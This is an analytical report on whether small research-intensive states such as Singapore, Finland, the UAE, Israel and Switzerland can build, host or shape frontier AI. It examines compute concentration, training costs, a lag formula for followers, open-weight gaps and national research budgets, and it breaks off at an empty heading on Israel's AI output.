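# Can small, research-intensive states host or shape frontier AI development?

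## What would it mean for a small state to matter in frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks in almost any field. Companies in the United States and China have made nearly all of them. Many other governments want some part in the technology, including those of small states, meaning countries of roughly 12 million people or fewer. A small state could build its own frontier model, host the computers or researchers of a company that builds one, or shape what those companies do through rules, standards or bargaining. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

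### How developers make and run a frontier model

The main ingredient of frontier AI is computing power, or compute. Developers get it from specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia supplied over 60 per cent of that total, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it. That makes TSMC a chokepoint, meaning a supplier of something that few others can provide and that buyers cannot quickly replace.

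Developers connect tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips into clusters, housed in data centres that draw as much power as small cities. Builders now take such a site from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a tracking page from the research institute Epoch AI. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. If that pace held, a government that planned a site today to match the current record, and built it in 14 to 21 months, would open it with between a quarter and an eighth of the new record capacity.

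To train a model, a developer starts with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data. The chips repeatedly adjust the weights so that the program gets better at predicting what comes next. After this initial training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks through "post-training", often by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). A growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training and from letting models use more compute while they work out an answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though more compute in the initial training still helps.

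Inference is running the finished model for users. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, regardless of how many people use it, while the cost of inference grows with use.

All this produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, which is why leading American companies guard theirs. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models give poorer countries and companies a shortcut. They can fine-tune one, training it a little further on a local language or a special task, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers can also distill a stronger model by training a new one on its outputs.

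### Where the frontier lies

One way to identify the frontier is to measure what models can do, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does by combining the results of many tests into a single score. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores have margins of error. Epoch AI estimates a 72 per cent chance that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so in practice the frontier is a group of several models whose exact order is unknown.

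Lawmakers have mostly used a cruder measure, the compute used in training. Its advantage is that a developer knows the number before anyone has tested the model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the statute, notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so 100,000 of them would take about twelve days at full speed to reach California's threshold. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so in practice it would take perhaps a month.

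The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Regulators presume that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer may contest the presumption by showing what the model can and cannot do, and that the European Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

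A small state that trains a model above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, or even the Californian one of 10^26, has not necessarily reached the frontier, because the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest run it knew of when it made the estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. A model that only just crosses the Californian threshold therefore uses about as much training compute as a leading model did a year before Grok 4, and one that only just crosses the European threshold is nearly two and a half years behind Grok 4. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed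 to raising it. A low threshold can still make sense for safety. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

### Who has the computers

By the usual estimate, the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the compute for frontier AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with this figure, which comes from a May 2025 count by Epoch AI. That count found about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip). The OECD essay gives almost the same figures for October 2025, with 5 per cent for the whole of Europe.

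In a newer count from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records were used to estimate where chips end up. It found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That leaves 18 per cent for everyone else, compared with 10 per cent in the older count, but the two counts use different methods, so the difference does not show that other countries are catching up. If anything, the American lead is widening. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), who used the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is the least certain part of any such estimate, since smugglers may have brought in about a third of its compute.

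Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of their machines are abroad, so a cluster they own in Singapore counts towards Singapore's share by location but an American company's share by ownership. The machines' users may also be elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, of its own country shares, that customers can reach many of the systems remotely through cloud services. Even the 10 to 18 per cent outside the two leading countries therefore overstates how much compute other governments could direct to their own purposes.

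*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) selects governments to study partly by whether they host a frontier developer. A jurisdiction "hosts no frontier developer" if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above SB 53's compute threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen states and territories, including Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Finland appears only as a member of the EU. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the threshold.

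The rule suits its purpose, which is to identify governments that cannot regulate a model at the point where someone creates it. It is less suited to other purposes because it relies on outsiders' estimates of a quantity that companies often keep secret, and because it goes by where a company is based rather than where the work happens. The United Kingdom therefore counts as having no frontier developer, presumably because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models and has its head office in London, has an American parent. A country could also have the world's largest data centre, full of OpenAI's chips, and still not host a frontier developer under this rule.

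### Tests for building, hosting and shaping

It is better to consider where a company is based separately from where its machines are. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) does this for the whole supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements, from raw materials to data governance. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, but only one of them involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four involve production or operations in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link shows government control.

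A state builds frontier AI, in the strict sense, if a domestically owned company, university or public body under its jurisdiction has trained a general-purpose model that, on release, performs at least as well as the best model anywhere did twelve months earlier. Allowing a year's lag is generous, because compute in the field grows fivefold in that time. Fine-tuning someone else's model does not count, since most of the capability comes from the original model. This excludes much of what governments now sponsor. CNAS found that most countries with model projects fine-tune open-weight models on local data. As of June 2026, another 21 projects were training models from scratch, but CNAS classes these as "sub-frontier".

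A state hosts frontier AI if a frontier developer trains or serves its frontier models on a cluster there, or has a research team there that works on them. An announced campus doesn't count until its machines are running, and a sales office doesn't count. A national supercomputer counts only if a frontier developer uses it. Hosting is the easiest of the three to check, because buildings and payrolls leave records. Its value is harder to judge, because a host government has some control over land, electricity and permits but may have no say in what the model does or who can use it.

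Shaping frontier AI is the vaguest ambition, so it needs the strictest test. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses "middle powers" for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. Plenty of states have that aim, and many have adopted strategies and rules, but few of these bind the companies that train the models. A state passes this test only if there is a documented change in how at least one frontier developer trains, tests, releases or sells a model, and evidence links that change to something the state did. Hosting a summit or publishing a framework does not count by itself.

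This will sometimes be unfair, because companies seldom explain why they changed course, and a government's quiet advice may have worked without leaving a trace. But it is probably more common for a government to take credit for something a company had already planned to do. If the European Commission uses its new powers to force a developer to change a model, Finland can claim a share of the credit only to the extent that it influenced the Commission.

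### Five small states

Singapore, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Switzerland are the main cases, and they have little in common beyond size and ambition. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, describes Singapore as a hub that welcomes both American and Chinese technology firms, and notes that Finland and Switzerland have powerful supercomputers. The UAE's strength is money. Together with Japan, it accounts for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment in what CNAS calls sovereign AI, meaning government-backed projects that tie domestic computers, models or data to national interests. CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money already spent. The population and GDP figures below are rounded values for 2024.

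| State | Population | GDP | Main asset in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 million | $550 billion | Hub for US and Chinese firms, with over 70 data centres |
| Finland | 5.6 million | $300 billion | LUMI, a public supercomputer shared with European partners |
| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | $540 billion | State capital |
| Israel | 10 million | $540 billion | Engineers, start-ups and the research centres of foreign firms |
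| Switzerland | 9 million | $940 billion | Alps, a public supercomputer, and the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL |

According to the OECD essay, American technology companies announced more than $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, about as much as Finland's economy produces in a year.

People often call such countries research-intensive, meaning that they spend a large share of GDP on research and development, but the label fits some of the five better than others. Israel spends a larger share than any other member of the OECD, and Switzerland and Finland are above the average for rich countries, but Singapore is somewhat below it and the UAE well below. The measure also includes every kind of research. Much of Switzerland's research spending comes from drug companies such as Roche and Novartis, and money spent on developing medicines raises the country's research intensity just as much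 as the same amount spent on training language models would.

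## What does a frontier model cost, and how cheaply can others follow?

Training a frontier model costs more every year, while training one as good as last year's best costs less. A small state's cost therefore depends on how far behind the leaders it is willing to be.

### What the leaders pay

The best-studied figure is the cost of the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this cost for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They added the cost of electricity to a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of the hardware's working life the training used up. By this method, the cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates instead gave similar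 growth (2.6 times a year) but costs about twice as high. If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Later estimates disagree about the pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. That fits the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, since the performance each dollar spent on chips buys rises 49 per cent a year, and 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run and finds that it rose only about tenfold, after inflation, between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. Poleg's data cover only some models, and outsiders know little about how companies have trained closed models since early 2025, so the data may omit the most recent record-setting runs.

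Company accounts cover much more than the final training run. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which covers the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

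These bills also include inference, the computing used to answer customers' requests. Epoch AI, working from press reports, splits Anthropic's 2025 compute costs into $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference.

Latecomers pay more for compute. Anthropic says that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Epoch AI estimates that the hourly rental price of a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, even though new chips do more work per dollar than old ones. Anthropic has responded by committing to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A government that decides next spring to rent a large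 cluster will have to bid for the remaining capacity.

A small state could build its own data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front, about an eighth of Finland's annual GDP, and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the up-front cost spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, but it rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Cheap electricity, which Nordic countries often advertise, makes little difference. The estimate's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 per cent average load and a 14 per cent overhead, mostly for cooling) imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year, so halving the price of power would cut the annual cost by three or four per cent.

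The leading developers rely on outside financing for the $38 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the hardware, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, and the unguaranteed part, which ranks behind the guaranteed debt for repayment, pays 8.5 per cent. Several small states could probably borrow at lower rates, but they don't have a business like Anthropic's, whose sales were running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, to make the payments.

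### Turning operations into dollars

Companies seldom publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can often estimate how many operations it took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second to operations per hour. Denain and Wu use the speed of the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which is 9.89×10^14 operations per second. They assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for the initial training and a price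 of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8×10^24 operations. At 25 per cent utilisation, one chip does about 8.9×10^17 operations in an hour, so the run needed about 6.5 million chip-hours, or about 3,000 chips working for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $13 million. Across the two ranges, the cost runs from $7 million to $33 million.

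The same calculation for Grok 4, with 5×10^26 operations, gives 560 million chip-hours and about $1.1 billion at rental prices. xAI owned many of its chips, so its own cost was probably closer to half that. Both estimates are probably too low for models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy than initial training does.

### What the experiments cost

A good university could afford $13 million for a final training run, but before that run a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 per cent of it paid for the final runs of the models it released.

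They could repeat the exercise for two much smaller developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both Chinese companies sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025, and 12.3 per cent of the $216 million Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. Final runs would make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments waste more chip time.

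If leaders spend most of their money finding out what works, followers who learn the answer could skip the search and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax does put a larger share into final runs than the leaders, but Z.ai's share is at most slightly larger. Even MiniMax's result depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu can only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind the videos.

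Three companies' accounts are too few to settle the matter, but they are a useful guide to budgeting. MiniMax and Z.ai spent between four and eight times as much on total research compute as on their final runs. At those ratios, a government training a model like Kimi K2.5 should expect to pay about $60 million to $105 million for compute, rather than the $13 million for the final runs alone.

It would also have to pay staff. In the first nine months of 2025 MiniMax spent $314 million, including $48 million on staff, and took in $53 million of revenue. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of the year, including $72 million on staff, and took in $27 million, according to Epoch AI. For four older models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues found that pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

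### How far behind a smaller budget puts a country

The two trends, dearer frontier models and cheaper copies of old ones, combine into a simple estimate of how far a follower will lag. Suppose the leaders spend C on a frontier model today, and that this figure has been growing by a factor of g each year. A model that led the field L years ago then cost C ÷ g^L at the time. Since then, better algorithms and cheaper chips have cut the cost of matching it by a factor of a each year. A follower can now do it for C ÷ (g × a)^L. Setting that equal to the follower's budget, B, and solving for L gives:

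L = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g × a)

For g, the range from 2.4 to 3.5 covers most of the estimates above. The value of a is harder to pin down. If a is 2.8, algorithms must improve by a factor of about 1.9 a year, since chips account for 1.49. A comparison between two OpenAI models suggests that this is about right. According to Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train in 2023 and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, took 4.9×10^24 and scores 141. OpenAI thus needed less than a quarter of the compute for a clearly better model two and a half years later, an improvement by a factor of at least 1.8 a year, or 2.7 with cheaper chips. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI had stronger models of its own to learn from when it made the later one.

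The price of running models has fallen at a similar speed. According to Epoch AI, the price for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than threefold a year. The costs of training and running models won't necessarily fall together, though.

If the follower has a tenth of the leaders' budget, the lag is ln(10) ÷ ln(2.4 × 2.8), or 1.2 years, with the slower growth in frontier costs, and 1.0 years with the faster. Other budgets give the following lags, in years:

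| Follower's budget as a share of the frontier's | Lag if frontier costs grow 2.4 times a year | Lag if they grow 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One fifth | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| One tenth | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One thirtieth | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| One hundredth | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the budget ratio, a country with a hundredth of the leader's budget is only twice as far behind as one with a tenth. The lag also depends only moderately on the choice of a. A follower with a tenth of the budget would lag by 1.4 to 1.8 years if chips got cheaper but algorithms did not improve at all (a = 1.5), and by 0.8 to 0.9 years if a were 5.

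If the leaders' budget keeps growing and the follower's doesn't, the lag grows by ln(g) ÷ ln(g × a) years each year, or about half a year. The follower's models still improve, but to keep the lag constant, it must raise its budget as fast as the leaders raise theirs.

The formula also gives the minimum budget for building frontier AI in the strict sense, which allows a lag of twelve months. That minimum is C ÷ (g × a), or 10 to 15 per cent of what the leaders spend.

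This illustration rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that money buys capability at a steady rate, that the follower pays the same prices as the leaders, that both budgets cover the same things, and that the follower can use every improvement in algorithms as soon as it appears. It also allows no time for buying chips or assembling a team. A follower that rents chips at short notice and hires from scratch would do worse than the table suggests, while one that could copy directly from the leaders' models would do better.

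### How far behind followers are in practice

The gap between closed models and the best open-weight ones is the nearest thing to a test of how cheaply others can follow. Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, with far less money than the American leaders. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They also have less computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

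The measured lag is shorter than the year or more that these figures would suggest. Epoch AI's May analysis found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap in October 2025 was three months. By the lag formula, a four-month gap would mean that the followers were spending about half as much as the leaders, which is hard to believe.

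Z.ai is one of the few followers with a published budget. It spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research compute, over slightly different periods. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 1.4 to 1.7 years. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, scored just under 145 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score eight months earlier, in April 2025.

Other comparisons give different lags, partly because the lag has changed and partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than a year after that model's release. It counts the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, as having matched GPT-4o after seven months. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind, the widest gap it records.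 It shows the lag shrinking since then to between 2 and 3.5 months.

There is good reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag, because developers can train on public test questions, or on very similar ones, and companies that compete on published scores have a strong incentive to do so. Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, open models were four to six months behind where the questions were public and eight to ten months behind where they were private. Some of the extra lag may come from the testing itself, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes work slightly worse.

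Tests of particular skills also show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture (September 2026) and six to seven months for hacking (October 2026).

The difference is easiest to see in hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American government testing institutes compared it with the leading closed models. One test covered 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on an average of twenty flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 finished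 once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance.

For general work, six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the gap than four. That is still a little less than the formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the money.

It also describes only the best followers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, of which just 23 beat every earlier open model. A new national model is much more likely to be like the other 301.

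### Why followers do better than their budgets suggest

The most direct shortcut is distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The follower gets the results of the leader's data collection and reinforcement learning without paying for either. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI did. Denain and Wu suggest that this may be one reason MiniMax could put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. The evidence that Z.ai distilled Claude is weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from the many web pages Claude has written.

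Distillation has limits. A follower can only distill a model it can use, and the leader can close accounts that send suspiciously many queries. Distillation also works best for matching a standard someone else has set. A government that wants its model to do something no existing model does, such as handle its own legal records well, has no stronger model to copy.

Published methods are slower to use but harder to cut off. Developers of open-weight models release them, often with a technical report, so the next developer can start from a design that works. Developers also learn from rumours, or by probing a model to work out how its makers trained it. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough, because a follower can then better choose which few experiments to run.

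The lag formula leaves all of this out and includes the full cost of discoveries that a follower may get for free. If shared knowledge saved a follower half of the leaders' costs, a tenfold difference in budgets would count as fivefold, and the predicted lag would fall to between eight and ten months, about what the private benchmarks show. This match proves little, since the saving can be chosen to fit, but it does mean that we don't need a mysterious advantage to explain how followers keep up. At the other extreme, a follower that knew OpenAI's whole recipe and had to pay only for the final runs could have matched OpenAI in 2024 with a tenth of its research compute. MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts show that real followers save far less than that.

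Whether the shortcuts will keep working is disputed. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a follower with fewer customers can't copy. The newsletter treats the long-run gap between open and closed models as a question of economics more than ability. It has also argued that the best closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, so open models are always catching up.

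A government that wants its own model can already download an open-weight model that is perhaps six to ten months behind the frontier, for free, and fine-tune it. If it instead trained one from scratch on a tenth of the leaders' budget, it would end up an estimated twelve to fifteen months behind, based on the formula. To match the free model, it would need to use the same shortcuts as the Chinese companies, and use them as well as they do. So a small state that trains from scratch needs some reason other than performance. It might want the experience, a model whose training data it can vouch for, or insurance in case foreign companies stop publishing their weights.

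### What keeping up would cost from here

How much a small state would need to spend in 2026 to stay within a year of the leaders depends on how much the leaders spend on research, which is uncertain. Anthropic's compute bill is running at close to $40 billion a year. If research and training still took 60 per cent of that, as in 2025, they would cost $24 billion. But Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast since then, so serving customers probably takes a larger share now. If research and training took 40 per cent, they would cost $16 billion.

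Ten to fifteen per cent of those sums is roughly $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion a year, or 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of Finland's GDP. If distillation and shared methods halved the bill, it would be less than many governments spend on a single large infrastructure project. But if costs kept growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, the bill would reach $14 billion to $30 billion after two more years, or 5 to 10 per cent of Finland's GDP. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably conclude that small and middle powers can control how they run and use models, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Pooling budgets with other countries would delay the point at which the bill becomes unaffordable by about two to two and a half years for each tenfold increase in money.

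The leaders may not be able to keep up the pace either. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used between 15 and 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share is growing. Within a few years they could use most of it, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would then need the whole industry's capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that this could happen unless AI sped up economic growth dramatically. Judging by Anthropic's deals, lenders are unlikely to hold them back before they reach that point.

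A slowdown would help followers, though not in every way. If frontier costs grew only 1.5 times a year, a follower with a flat budget would fall a little over three months further behind each year, instead of six. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' money would be 1.6 years behind, further than before, because older models would no longer be so much cheaper than new ones. But a year's lag would matter less, because the leaders' models would be improving more slowly.

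## Does heavy research spending buy a place at the frontier?

Staying within a year of the leading developers would cost roughly $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion a year in research computing. Several small states already spend many times that on research of all kinds, and Israel spends a larger share of its income on research than any other rich country. If research money were enough, Israel should be at the frontier or close behind it.

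### Shares of income and sums of money

Research intensity counts all research done inside a country, including work that foreign companies pay for. In March 2026, the OECD reported that Israel had the highest research intensity in 2024, at 6.8 per cent, followed by South Korea at 5.1 per cent. The average was 2.7 per cent for OECD members and 2.1 per cent for the European Union. The OECD scheduled a revision for 30 September, so the final figures may differ slightly.

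The other figures in the table are less reliable. Those for Taiwan, Sweden and the United States come from a digest of the OECD release on an American campaign website, Czarnik for Senate. Those for Switzerland and Finland are for 2023 and come from a blog post that repeats OECD data, *Which Countries Are Allocating the Highest Percentage of GDP* (2025). Singapore and the UAE aren't OECD members, and their percentages are approximations from their own national statistics from the early 2020s. South Korea's figures are for 2025 and come from IANS's *Research and development spending in S. Korea up 6 pc* (2026). Most of the dollar totals are the percentage multiplied by GDP at market exchange rates.

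| Country | Research spending, % of GDP | Rough yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6.8 | $37 billion |
| South Korea | 5.2 | $104 billion |
| Taiwan | 4.1 | $32 billion |
| Sweden | 3.6 | $22 billion |
| United States | 3.5 | $1,009 billion |
| Switzerland | 3.3 | $31 billion |
| Finland | 3.1 | $9 billion |
| Singapore | about 2 | $11 billion |
| UAE | about 1.5 | $8 billion |

Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was more than Finland spends on research in all fields in a year. At that rate, its annual bill would be slightly more than Israel's entire annual research spending. Much of the bill pays for serving customers, so the comparison is a little unfair to the countries. But even to match the part that probably goes to research and training, Israel would have to give up roughly half of its other research.

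Some comparisons make small countries look richer than this. Gowder, using OECD data for 2023, finds that Israel spends about $3,420 per person on research, compared with $2,850 in the United States and $2,779 in South Korea. Those figures use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The OECD warns that the available conversion rates suit whole economies better than research. At those rates, China's research spending is level with America's, but at market exchange rates it is about half.

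For frontier AI, market exchange rates are the better guide, because a buyer in Tel Aviv pays for Nvidia's chips in dollars. Purchasing power matters more for salaries, which take up most research spending. Labour made up 74.2 per cent of Israeli companies' in-house research spending in 2023, according to ANI's *Research, development spending in Israel's business sector hits 36 billion* (2025), which draws on Israel's statistics bureau. In the estimates for older frontier models, staff made up less than half of the cost. A country can therefore have a very large research budget but very little of the kind of spending needed to train large models.

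### Counting the models

Stanford HAI counted 95 "notable" AI models released in 2025. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. About six others came from places that the index doesn't chart. Europe's total is two, the French and British models, so Switzerland, Sweden and Finland had none. Israel, Singapore and the UAE aren't on the chart, and one of them may have produced one or two of the uncharted models. None of their companies or universities is among the twenty organisations that the index lists, but that isn't conclusive, because no French or Canadian organisation is listed either.

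Epoch AI decides case by case whether a model is notable. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, having historical significance or attracting many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the resulting list is hand-picked and not a complete count. Stanford HAI took its snapshot of the list in February 2026, before researchers had much time to cite models from late 2025. Apertus, an open model that Swiss federal universities released in September 2025, was not on the list. A notable model can be well behind the frontier, so a country with no notable models has probably not built a frontier one.

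In principle, the index credits a model to every country where an author of the paper introducing it works, but in practice the count seems to follow the company's head office. Google had twelve notable models in 2025, while the United Kingdom had one in total, although Google DeepMind has a large research staff in London. Under a strict authorship rule, Israel would probably get credit for a few models, because Google and Nvidia both have research centres there.

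### Who pays for research in Israel

The Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds technology companies, puts Israel's percentage at 6.35 per cent for 2023 in its *2025 Overview*. It says this covers only civilian research, so the total including military research is higher. Defence also contributes indirectly, because the army's technical units train many of the engineers whom companies later hire. The Authority adds that the Israeli state spends little on research by international standards.

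Much of the money comes from abroad. Foreign sources paid for 47 per cent of Israeli business research in 2023, against an OECD average of 9 per cent, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *47% of R&D in Israel in 2023 Was Funded by Foreign Investors*. They include companies, venture capital funds, institutional investors and public bodies. Foreign investors supplied 70 per cent of venture capital in 2025, and this figure understates their role because Israeli venture funds also raise much of their money abroad.

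Foreign companies also do much of the research. In 2023, firms that belonged to foreign groups carried out 49.3 per cent of in-house business research. This share only partly overlaps with the 47 per cent. A research centre funded by its American parent counts towards both figures, while an Israeli start-up funded by American venture capital counts only towards the 47 per cent. The industry association IATI (2026) counts about 430 multinationals in Israel, which employ some 90,000 people, about 23 per cent of the high-tech workforce.

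Israel therefore ranks first partly because it hosts research by companies such as Intel and Google, whose budgets the government can't redirect towards a national language model. Private business accounted for 92 per cent of Israeli research spending in 2023, or about $28.3 billion. That left roughly $2.5 billion for universities, hospitals and government laboratories, about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in three weeks.

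### What Israel has produced in AI

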